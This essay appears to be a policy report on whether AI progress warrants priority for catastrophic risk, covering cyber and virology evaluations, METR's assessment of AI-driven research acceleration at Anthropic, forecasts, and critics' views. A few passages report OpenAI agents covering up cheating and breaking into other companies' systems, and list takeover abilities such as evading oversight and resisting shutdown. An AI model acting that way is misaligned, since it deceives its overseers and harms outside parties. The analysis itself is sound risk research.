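None of this was a catastrophe, and no hospital or power station was reported to have lost service. Stronger models also help defenders, and OpenAI had Astra write reports and repairs for the flaws it found in the browser and the operating system. Whether attackers or defenders gain more will depend on how quickly organisations install such repairs, which has little to do with AI. For cyberattack, the capability reply has good evidence that the ability is real and growing fast, but much weaker evidence that it can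 cause mass harm against defended infrastructure.

### Virology on paper

Biology is different because making a dangerous virus takes physical work, which requires equipment, materials and hands-on experience that a chatbot does not supply. A chatbot could give advice, and researchers have found the quality of that advice easiest to test.

The best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test, by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Its 322 questions, some with pictures, cover practical laboratory work, especially what to do when an experiment goes wrong. SecureBio says the test concentrates on methods that could be used for both medicine and weapons but leaves out plainly hazardous material. Each question describes a situation and lists between four and ten statements. A model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one, so a random guess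 succeeds about once in 16 tries on the shortest questions and less often on longer ones.

| Who took the test | Score |
|---|---|
| 36 expert virologists, on average | 22.1% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 55.8% |

GPT-5.5 scored higher than every expert who took the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives its successor's score, and OpenAI reported Astra's. The three models' scores are close together, which suggests slower progress in biology than in cyberattack in 2026.

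The strict marking makes the gap between models and experts look larger than it is. Suppose each question has six statements, each judged independently. The experts' overall score of 22% then requires getting 78% of the individual statements right, and the model's 56% requires 91%. The model still has a clear advantage, but the experts' score doesn't mean they understood only a fifth of the material.

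In another laboratory test, Astra was given published procedures with serious errors inserted. It explained how to fix 41% of them, while experts at the 80th percentile managed 54%. So the models don't beat experts at every kind of written laboratory advice, let alone at laboratory work.

### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial to find out whether such advice helps people do laboratory work (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Half could use the internet with all AI tools blocked. The rest could use both the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters turned off.

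Without being taught how, the participants had to complete tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that stood in for a dangerous one. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). But AI seemed to help with growing cells, which 69% of the AI group managed, against 55% of the internet group. The AI group also got further through the procedures. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the internet group.

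Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might make no difference or might make success less likely. The estimated probability that AI helps is about 86%.

The completion rates of 5.2% in the AI group and 6.6% in the internet group are very weak evidence that fears about biological weapons are exaggerated. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. The researchers had planned for about 40% of the AI group and 19% of the internet group to finish, a 2.1-fold improvement. That figure lies inside the interval, so the trial neither rules out nor confirms an improvement of that size.

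The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which helps explain the low success rates. The AI group ordered materials sooner, but because of these errors it was no more likely to order the right ones. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because they could watch someone do the work. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to see it as less useful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

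A real attempt would be harder than the trial in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and didn't require anybody to combine the steps into one project. It could also be easier, since someone with a serious purpose could take longer than eight weeks or already have some training. SecureBio thought the refusals it met in GPT-5.5 would probably limit how much the model could help a novice. It thought the model might still help experienced people by finding the bottlenecks in a project and suggesting directions for research, which a trial with novices can't test.

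The models have also changed. Most of the trial took place before GPT-5 came out, and participants had access to GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Newer models could plausibly avoid errors like the wrong sequences and materials. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

### What OpenAI concluded about biological weapons

OpenAI rates Astra as High in biology and chemistry, one level below Critical. High means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. The rating, which OpenAI calls a precaution, rests partly on four written tests. Astra exceeded the company's warning level on three of them, but two of the four tests may be close to saturation. One of those three results depends on counting refusals as correct answers. Without them, Astra would have scored 63%, below that test's warning level of 80%. OpenAI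 says further studies in real laboratories may change its conclusion.

A Critical rating would mean that a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process without human involvement. OpenAI tests for this with biological prediction problems based mostly on unpublished experiments. The table shows the best result for any version of Astra.

| What the model has to predict | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Warning level |
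|---|---|---|---|
| Which variants of a virus shell will assemble well | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How changes to a human protein affect its function | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which bat coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| How a virus that infects bacteria will evolve (lower is better) | not given | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Astra passed none of these warning levels and, on the tests where OpenAI gives both models' scores, clearly improved on Sol in only one. By Irregular's count, though, Astra solved 86 hacking challenges, up from Sol's 34. The warning levels are rough, because OpenAI set them after internal discussion and, for three of the four tests, a survey of 14 outside experts. But the limited improvement from Sol to Astra on these tests doesn't depend on where the levels are set.

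A company that rates its own product has reasons to be both too strict and too lenient. In biology, the cautious choice added little burden, because OpenAI had already placed earlier models under the same kind of safeguards. The High rating, made as a precaution, is therefore weak evidence that Astra would help a novice make a weapon. It does show that OpenAI can no longer rule this out with written tests.

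### Why the two domains differ

Cyberattack and biological weapons work differ largely in how easily an attempt can be repeated. A software agent that succeeds on only 2% of attempts can easily make the 256 attempts that almost guarantee one success. If each attempt requires growing cells for a week, 256 attempts will take nearly five years. This also affects training, because a program can check thousands of solutions to a coding problem in a day, but a company can't run laboratory experiments that quickly. A failed program also usually produces an error message, whereas a dish of dead cells may not reveal what went wrong.

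AI agents that can program could weaken this barrier. Biologists increasingly use specialised AI models to design and analyse proteins, and building such a model is a programming task. SecureBio tested whether agents could rebuild published biological models from the papers that describe them. A version of Astra without refusals reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for Sol. Developers sometimes restrict access to such tools for safety, but the restriction is much less effective if an agent can rebuild the tool. For this reason, AISI tested in October whether coding agents could re-create such tools from limited information. Laboratory robots could weaken the barrier further, and GPT-5.5 did well when SecureBio asked it to write the code for one.

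So the capability reply is well supported for cyberattack, where models train on tasks very close to the dangerous skill, and unsettled for biological weapons. A larger trial could narrow the uncertainty. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI and AI doubles that rate, researchers would need roughly 350 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting the difference, more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, while the typical leader on the Epoch Capabilities Index has kept its place for about seven weeks. Results published on that schedule will nearly always be about models that companies have already replaced.

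## Whether the gains speed up AI research itself

If AI helps build its successors, companies may replace their models even faster than they do now. AI research also suits agents much better than biology does, because almost all of the work happens on computers.

The ability to speed up AI research matters more to the plateau argument than any other, because past progress is a poor guide to a process that is speeding up. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that in some economic models, automated AI research compresses many years of progress at the current rate into months. If AI were speeding up research, Sacks's evidence against a rapid take-off would also be weaker. If several companies sped up together and used AI mainly as an assistant, the leading companies could stay level and people could still direct and check the models.

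Recursive self-improvement means AI systems speeding up the development of more capable ones. Anthropic uses the term more strictly in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), for a system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help. "We are not there yet," it wrote. But AI can speed up human researchers long before it can replace them.

### When one improvement speeds up the next

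A simple model shows what the feedback needs in order to sustain itself. Divide progress into rounds, each of which improves AI by the same amount. Researchers use up the easier ideas first, so each round takes d times as much work as the one before. But each round also produces better AI, which makes the work go s times as fast. If round n takes a time T_n, then

$$T_{n+1} = T_n \times \frac{d}{s}$$

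Suppose the first round takes 12 months and each round needs 1.5 times as much work as the last.

| Speed-up from each round (s) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12 months | 15 months | 19 months | 23 months |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 9 months | 7 months | 5 months |

Progress accelerates only if s is greater than d, and it holds steady if they are equal. For progress not to slow, each improvement has to make the next one at least as easy to obtain. In the bottom row, infinitely many rounds would take only four years in total. Physical limits would stop any real process well before that, but possibly not before AI had become far more capable than it is now.

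In the top row, AI makes research faster in every round, yet progress slows down. Evidence that AI helps researchers therefore does not by itself show that the process can sustain itself. The model also leaves out any resources companies add from outside, such as more chips and staff, which could keep progress going in the top row for as long as someone paid for them.

### Anthropic's measures of automation

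According to The Decoder, Anthropic's programmers produced about eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before they used coding agents. Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In a March survey of 130 employees, the median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without it. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

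Thomas Kwa, who led METR's original paper on time horizons, thinks the code figure is still evidence of a large gain. He argues that if the new code is as good and as compact as the old, standard economic assumptions imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output (Kwa 2026). He says this is his own opinion and that others at METR disagree.

A formula that economists often use shows how such an argument can work:

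$$\text{output} = \text{code}^{\,c} \times \text{other work}^{\,1-c}$$

Here c is the share of a researcher's time that goes to coding. If c is one third and the other work stays the same, eight times as much code doubles output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. But if half of the new code is padding, useful code increases only fourfold, and output rises by a factor of 1.6. So the conclusion depends on the quality of code that outsiders can't inspect.

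In September, Anthropic also said that Claude, under human supervision, "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. Neither figure measures how fast the models are improving, which also depends on having good ideas and enough computing power to test them.

### METR's investigation

METR investigated that question from inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. It asked whether the company's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything would soon prevent further acceleration.

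Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training computation and staff numbers, and historical data on the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms. METR also saw how much code the company wrote, what it spent on running agents, and what employees said in internal surveys. METR interviewed about 15 key employees, though not on the most sensitive topics, and met often with two researchers who specialise in measuring this kind of acceleration. Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases.

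The clearest public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which METR calls the AECI. After October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Based on all the evidence, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. That range is rightly wider than the statistical interval, which can't account for the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing.

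Much of the case depends on models the public had not seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 in a document published with Claude Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure was higher because it included newer internal models.

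Zvi Mowshowitz thinks someone who looked only at the public models could still have claimed that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise unchanged pace. Mythos Preview scored about 6 points above Anthropic's earlier trend, which put it five months ahead, but Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was back on the trend. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) had doubted that Mythos showed an acceleration because it was a single result and might reflect an unusually large increase in training computation. The internal models are a good answer to his first doubt. On the second, METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration.

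This result is surprising. METR had expected a marked acceleration to be hard to achieve, because research gets harder and progress relies heavily on growing computation. By one estimate, better algorithms account for 46% of past growth in time horizons and computation for the rest. If that split also applied to Anthropic's index, and computation kept contributing as much as before, everything else would have to contribute more than three times as much for the index to grow twice as fast. The index and time horizons are different measures, so this is only a rough guide.

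### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed, again with great uncertainty, that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. It thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. The 80% applies to the increase in speed, not to all of Anthropic's progress. If the pace went from 1 to 2, AI added 0.8, so the pace without AI would have been 1.2. The table shows the same calculation for both ends of METR's range, keeping AI's share at 80%.

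| Pace relative to the earlier period | Pace without AI's help | Speed-up due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 times |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 times |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 times |

Even the central estimate, that AI made progress about two thirds faster, is much lower than the gains Anthropic's employees report for themselves. In informal polls in October, employees using the best internal model said on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. That was double the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't add up to an equal gain for the company. In its trials with programmers, METR had already found that such estimates can be quite unreliable.

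The polls and METR's estimate could both be right, though. Suppose AI can't speed up a share q of the time that research takes, such as waiting for a training run to finish, and makes the rest x times faster. The overall speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{q + (1-q)/x}$$

If AI does not speed up 45% of research work (q) and makes the rest 12 times faster (x), research as a whole goes only about twice as fast. Even if AI did the rest instantly, research would go only 2.2 times as fast. The size of the share that AI does not speed up, and whether better models can shrink it, therefore matter more than how productive individual researchers feel.

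Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly helped human researchers and seldom made fully autonomous contributions. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. This fits METR's separate tests, in which models did a week of programming but designed no evaluations that its researchers found useful. But METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role at Anthropic.

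### Evidence that the public can't see

Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public from the published version. METR submitted about 100 pages and says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on METR's judgment far more than is ideal.

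McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. This argument is reasonable, but it also serves Anthropic's interests. Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later that month, so an independent finding that its research had doubled in speed could have helped it commercially. METR didn't stand to gain from the sale. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

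Anthropic had sounded more cautious in its August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below twofold. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from one leading indicator in the private report that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before, and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more.

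When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it said the speed-up was at least 1.5. All of these statements are compatible with METR's figure, since 1.97 is less than 2 and 1.9 is more than 1.5. But someone who read only the public statements would have expected a smaller acceleration than METR found. According to KSL, METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

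In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after the main assessment, saying Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold it calls "dramatic acceleration". These judgments are compatible, because a model that couldn't cause a catastrophe itself may still help people build a more dangerous one much sooner than they expected.

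### Other reasons for a faster pace

Extra spending is an obvious alternative explanation for the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation, but Anthropic could have run more experiments, hired more researchers or bought better data. Its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, according to Todd's figures. METR had data on some of these inputs but still warned that it might have given too little weight to causes other than AI. If spending explains most of the acceleration, the pace should fall back once spending stops growing so quickly. However, better models also bring in more revenue, so AI improvements help fund further ones, though more slowly than if AI sped up the research directly.

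Anthropic may also have been catching up. OpenAI's models held the record on the public Epoch index in August and December 2025, and an Anthropic model held it by June 2026. If the best score among a company's rivals rises by 14 points a year, and the company goes from 4 points behind that score to 4 points ahead of it in a year, the company gains 22 points. That is about 1.6 times its rivals' pace, even though their progress hasn't accelerated.

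The public index partly supports this explanation. In the ten months after GPT-5, the record rose by about 15 points a year, close to the earlier trend and far from double. But catching up can't explain gains that Anthropic made after it took the lead, and Anthropic finished training the three internal models after June. Rivals presumably had unreleased models too, so the public index can't show how far ahead Anthropic was.

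The measured acceleration also depends on the choice of baseline. METR says there are reasons to think that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. If a normal pace would have been 1.4 times as fast as that, the measured acceleration falls from a factor of 1.9 to about 1.4, which is still faster than normal but much less alarming.

Anthropic's index also focuses on tasks that a machine can check, and METR is less sure how far the acceleration extends to broader, less well-specified work. OpenAI's agents still fail most research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so scores on such an index could start rising twice as fast without a similar gain in research ability. This limitation matters more for deciding which ideas deserve months of computing time than for work with clear measures of success, such as making a training program run faster.

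METR may also have made errors in the other direction. It says some growth rates had recently risen again, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful the models became in practice. Together, the alternative explanations could plausibly account for much of the doubling, and METR's range goes as low as 1.3. They make it hard to say how much AI contributed, but they don't support the claim that progress at Anthropic had stalled, since METR's whole range is above 1.

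### Whether the acceleration will continue

One would expect a doubled pace near the start of a self-sustaining process, but a one-off improvement in tools could also produce it. The doubling suggests that AI now speeds up research substantially, which helps to estimate s in the model. It helps much less in estimating d, the rate at which further improvements get harder to find. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed this problem in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 METR note about a new paper on whether the feedback could be strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

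METR looked for signs that d was large and found no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic. It also didn't find that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, data, or computing power for training or experiments was likely to prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of these obstacles changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its conclusion. Mowshowitz says Anthropic redacted the analysis of these obstacles, so outsiders can't check whether METR missed any.

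Later measurements could show whether AI has given research a one-off boost or whether each gain is speeding up the next. At twice its old pace, Anthropic makes the progress that used to take a year in six months. If the boost was one-off, the same amount of further progress should also take about six months, or longer as ideas get harder to find. If each gain is speeding up the next, it should take less than six months, and the same amount after that should take even less. But a sudden rise in spending could also shorten these intervals, so METR would need to track the company's other inputs too.

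### The forecasts of November 2026

Forecasters revised their dates without waiting for such measurements, and the AI Futures Project changed its dates more than most. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the project expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The project began to return to earlier dates in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), in which its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for an AI that could replace all of a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

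After METR's assessment, the project's forecasters all thought that an AI able to take over AI research would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. One of them, Eli Lifland, had previously put his median at about 2030. The forecasters put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. According to Mowshowitz, Kokotajlo had given an acceleration like the one METR found only about a 4% chance.

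The project wrote that METR's estimates, "if they're right", put the acceleration five months ahead of the one in *AI 2027*, and it named METR's assessment as the biggest single influence on its new dates. The revision therefore does not independently confirm METR's result. If Anthropic was mostly catching up, or if the earlier period was unusually slow, the new dates lose much of their support.

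Still, careful forecasters had underestimated the pace. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data and calculated that Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027, and that near-full automation by the end of that year was plausible. The calculation assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to automate than the ones Claude already leads, which seems unlikely if they depend more on judgment about what to try.

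Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought AI systems might take control from people within 6 to 12 months, and he called for a pause. Such a takeover would require rapid progress, but also AI that tries to take control and that nobody can stop. METR's assessment is evidence only about how fast AI is progressing. Mowshowitz shares Christiano's concern, but he put the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also worried that some people were treating superintelligence that year as expected rather than possible.

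He also warned that small differences in the rate of acceleration can lead to very different dates. To see this in the feedback model, suppose a year's worth of progress at the old pace now takes six months. Eight years' worth would then take about two years if each year's worth takes 20% less time than the one before, four years if each takes the same time, and nearly six if each takes 10% longer.

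## Whether the pace of progress should decide the priority

Changing one assumption about the speed of AI research can move the expected arrival of very powerful AI by several years. Both sides of the dispute tend to treat such a shift as decisive, but neither explains how much it should change the priority of catastrophic risk.

### What a forecast date changes

Ryan Greenblatt thinks the pace of progress should usually make little difference to people's decisions. In his view, someone who gives AGI even odds of arriving within 15 years should make nearly the same decisions as someone who gives it even odds of arriving within 6. He cares more about the chance of very short timelines, and thinks strategy should change substantially if the chance that AI fully automates AI research within three years rose from 20% to 50%. Mowshowitz agrees, and thinks the chance of disaster likewise calls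 for much the same response anywhere between 10% and 90%.

A simple model helps to test this. Suppose AGI has the same chance of arriving in every year, provided it hasn't arrived already. Statisticians call this a constant hazard. If the median is m years away, the chance that AGI arrives within t years is

$$P(t) = 1 - 2^{-t/m}$$

A forecast with a median of 6 years until AGI corresponds to a chance of about 11% each year, and one with a median of 15 years corresponds to about 4.5%. The chance of AGI within three years is 29% on the first forecast and 13% on the second.

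The first chance is 2.3 times the second. For a safety measure that helps only if AGI arrives within three years, switching to the later forecast therefore divides the expected benefit by 2.3. If the benefit was ten times the cost before, it is still more than four times the cost. The decision changes only for measures that were close calls. Greenblatt's view is therefore stronger for measures that cost little compared with the damage they might prevent than for expensive ones, such as strict limits on computing power.

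The model also gives some reason to doubt his distinction between medians and short-term chances. Moving the median from 15 years to 6 adds 16 percentage points to the three-year chance, about half the 30-point rise he says should matter. He could reply that real forecasts don't have the model's shape, since two people can agree about the next three years and disagree about the following thirty.

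The shape of the distribution matters a great deal. A constant hazard makes AGI no more likely to arrive in the tenth year than in the first, even though companies build on each year's work. If the hazard instead grows in proportion to elapsed time, the exponent in the formula becomes −(t/m)². The chance of AGI within three years then falls to 16% for a median of 6 years and 3% for a median of 15, a ratio of about six to one. On that assumption, the disagreement between 6 and 15 years matters much more than Greenblatt suggests.

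Three years is also an arbitrary cut-off. A better one is the time governments need to prepare by passing laws, training inspectors, and securing power stations and hospitals. The table uses the constant hazard again and shows the chance that AGI arrives before preparations started today are finished, and how many percentage points higher that chance is if they start a year later.

| Preparation time | Too late, 6-year median | Too late, 15-year median | Added by a year's delay, 6-year median | Added by a year's delay, 15-year median |
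|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 29% | 13% | 7.7 points | 3.9 points |
| 10 years | 69% | 37% | 3.4 points | 2.8 points |
| 20 years | 90% | 60% | 1.1 points | 1.8 points |

Someone whose median forecast is 15 years away and who thinks preparation takes ten years should put the chance of being too late at 37%, compared with 29% for someone whose median is six years away and who thinks preparation takes three. So two officials can argue about the pace of AI when they should be arguing about how long preparations such as securing a hospital take.

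If preparation takes ten years, delaying it by another year does almost as much damage on the later forecast as on the earlier one. If it takes twenty years, the delay does more damage on the later forecast, because on the earlier one AGI would probably arrive before preparation was finished anyway. People who expect AGI soon therefore have reason to favour quick measures. If progress is slower, slow measures such as founding a research field become more worthwhile, which fits Lawfare's argument that extra years are a chance to prepare better.

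The model leaves out the value of partial preparation and assumes that people know today what to prepare for. The best argument for waiting is that early rules may address the wrong danger. AGI might also arrive without a catastrophe, and a serious cyberattack or a released pathogen could come before AGI.

### Whether anyone has a usable probability

This arithmetic requires a probability, and some critics doubt that anyone has one worth using. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasts of human extinction lack the justification that public policy needs. Forecasters have to compare AI with past events, such as economic transformations or accidents that killed many people. In their view, none of these shows whether people can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.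 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anybody who gives such a number is making "a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

But if nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophe, officials can't justify waiting by saying the chance is small. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, imagines government scientists who report a substantial risk that a new technology will do enormous harm but can't put a number on it. He argues that policymakers should still deal with such risks now.

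Analysts can also express ignorance without hiding it in a single figure. CSET's *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends using two numbers, belief and plausibility. Belief is the weight of the evidence that supports a claim, and plausibility is the weight of all the evidence that doesn't contradict it. Suppose an analyst thinks 10% of the evidence supports a claim, 40% counts against it and 50% is compatible with either. The belief is 10%, and the plausibility is 60% (10% plus 50%). An official who sees both numbers can see that the main problem is missing evidence, which is a reason to pay for more testing.

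### Better AI, slow adoption

Some of the most serious critics of the focus on catastrophe don't rely on the plateau argument. Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, before GPT-5. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world but remained tools. They describe a future in which AI is far more advanced than it is today, and they don't claim that progress will stop there.

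Narayanan and Kapoor separate three processes that run at different speeds. Researchers invent better methods, companies turn the methods into products, and people and organisations adopt the products and change how they work. Each process has its own limits. A hospital, for example, can't reorganise itself every time a company releases a model. They therefore expect the major economic and social effects to take decades, even if methods improve quickly. They also expect people to stay in control and to spend a growing share of their work directing and supervising AI.

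Rising benchmark scores don't refute this, because they measure the first stage. The lag between METR's tests and real work at OpenAI fits it quite well. But slow adoption protects against some harms much better than others. AI can replace millions of workers only if many employers adopt it, whereas a criminal who attacks a power company can use a new tool without anyone's permission. AI companies are also the earliest users of what they build. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of a test inside OpenAI, so no customer had to adopt them first.

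Slow adoption is only part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They also want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major goal, and to meet catastrophic risks mainly through resilience, the capacity to withstand damage and recover from it. They think drastic measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence, such as a licensing system that only a few rich companies could satisfy, would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. Its likely harms would then resemble those of earlier technologies, such as inequality.

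That is a good reason to ask what harm each measure would do if the fear behind it proved wrong, but a less convincing reason to give catastrophe little attention. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. They could be right about the median while a much worse outcome remained likely enough to justify preparing for it, just as a city can expect no earthquake this year and still enforce its building code. Resilience also works best when damage comes slowly enough for people to learn from it. A network that can recover from a hundred small attacks over time might not recover if they all came at once.

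Officials can at least monitor the risk of losing human control by watching for specific abilities, without taking any view on when AGI will arrive. According to Axios, the International AI Safety Report of 2026 concluded that the AI systems of the time could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, AI would have to become much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding what it does, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. In July, OpenAI's agents covered up cheating and broke into another company's systems, which is far from a takeover but is some evidence on two of these abilities.

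### The demand for a pathway

Breakthrough Journal's essayists, who have spent much of their careers assessing predictions of environmental catastrophe, raise another objection. They want anyone who predicts an AI catastrophe to describe the steps that would lead to it. In their experience, new risks usually turn out to resemble old ones, and remedies are more readily available than either alarmed or dismissive people suppose.

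Their example is a 2025 study in which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, tried to rule out various ways for AI to cause extinction. According to the essay, RAND ruled out nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads to kill everyone, though they could kill hundreds of millions or perhaps billions. But RAND found that AI could plausibly cause extinction by deliberately heating the planet, because it might secretly make huge quantities of powerful greenhouse gases. The essayists ask why an AI that could secretly take over industry on that scale couldn't make more warheads.

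That is a fair question, and it exposes a problem with using extinction as the standard. A nuclear war that killed a billion people would deserve very high priority whether or not anyone survived. The essayists agree, and complain that the debate focuses on far-fetched extinction scenarios rather than plausible catastrophes involving human misuse. They therefore reject the ranking of risks that many AI safety advocates use, but accept that governments must deal with catastrophic risks.

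The weakness of demanding a detailed pathway is that it favours dangers people already understand. One written a month before the Hugging Face attack would probably not have included hundreds of agents organising it on a message board. Engineers guard against failures they can't foresee with general protections, such as isolating a system, limiting its permissions and keeping a way to shut it off. These make sense even without a complete account of what might go wrong.

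The essayists also call the idea of misalignment incoherent, because people apply the word both to a model that obeys an instruction to make a weapon and to one that disobeys its instructions by hacking a website. The word does cover two different problems, but each is clear enough when described separately. One is what a company should let its customers do, and the other is whether the company can keep its own system within limits.

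### Whose expertise counts

The science writer Philip Ball objects to arguing over the probability that AI will wipe out humanity. In Prospect, he discusses the alarm that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, put the chance of this happening within a decade above 10%. Hinton called that figure "not unreasonable" on British television, and the presenter responded only with shock. Ball writes that AI companies have cultivated a myth that only they understand what they build, and that their predictions of doom reinforce it.

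Ball quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who says that journalists accept what industry insiders tell them, whether the insiders are enthusiastic or frightened, and put outside critics in a "sceptics box". She wants many other kinds of expertise to count. That is reasonable even if one shares Hubinger's fears, because knowing how to train a model doesn't make anyone an expert on epidemics, electricity grids or regulation. All three affect whether a dangerous ability leads to mass deaths.

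Ball also criticises the idea of AGI. He says companies define it as a collection of abilities that are technically achievable and commercially useful, such as mathematics, and leave out empathy. If so, reaching AGI would reveal little about intelligence in the human sense. However, attacking a computer network doesn't require empathy. Companies select abilities because they are measurable and profitable, and these include programming, which is very close to the most dangerous ability for which there is good evidence.

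The best reply to both of them is that a biased source can still be right. Companies that profit from a reputation for powerful technology have a motive to exaggerate, so their statements are weak evidence. But AISI, a government body, has also reported rapid gains in AI's cyber abilities, and Marcus, a persistent critic of the industry, considers AI-assisted bioterrorism realistic. Outsiders can't check much of METR's evidence about Anthropic. This supports Bender's complaint about power, and it is also a reason to give independent evaluators more access.

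TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks fears of an AI takeover are overblown and that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because AI will control what people read and hear. If AI keeps improving, whoever controls it will have more influence, so progress in reasoning models and agents strengthens his case.

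### Rival claims on attention, or shared remedies

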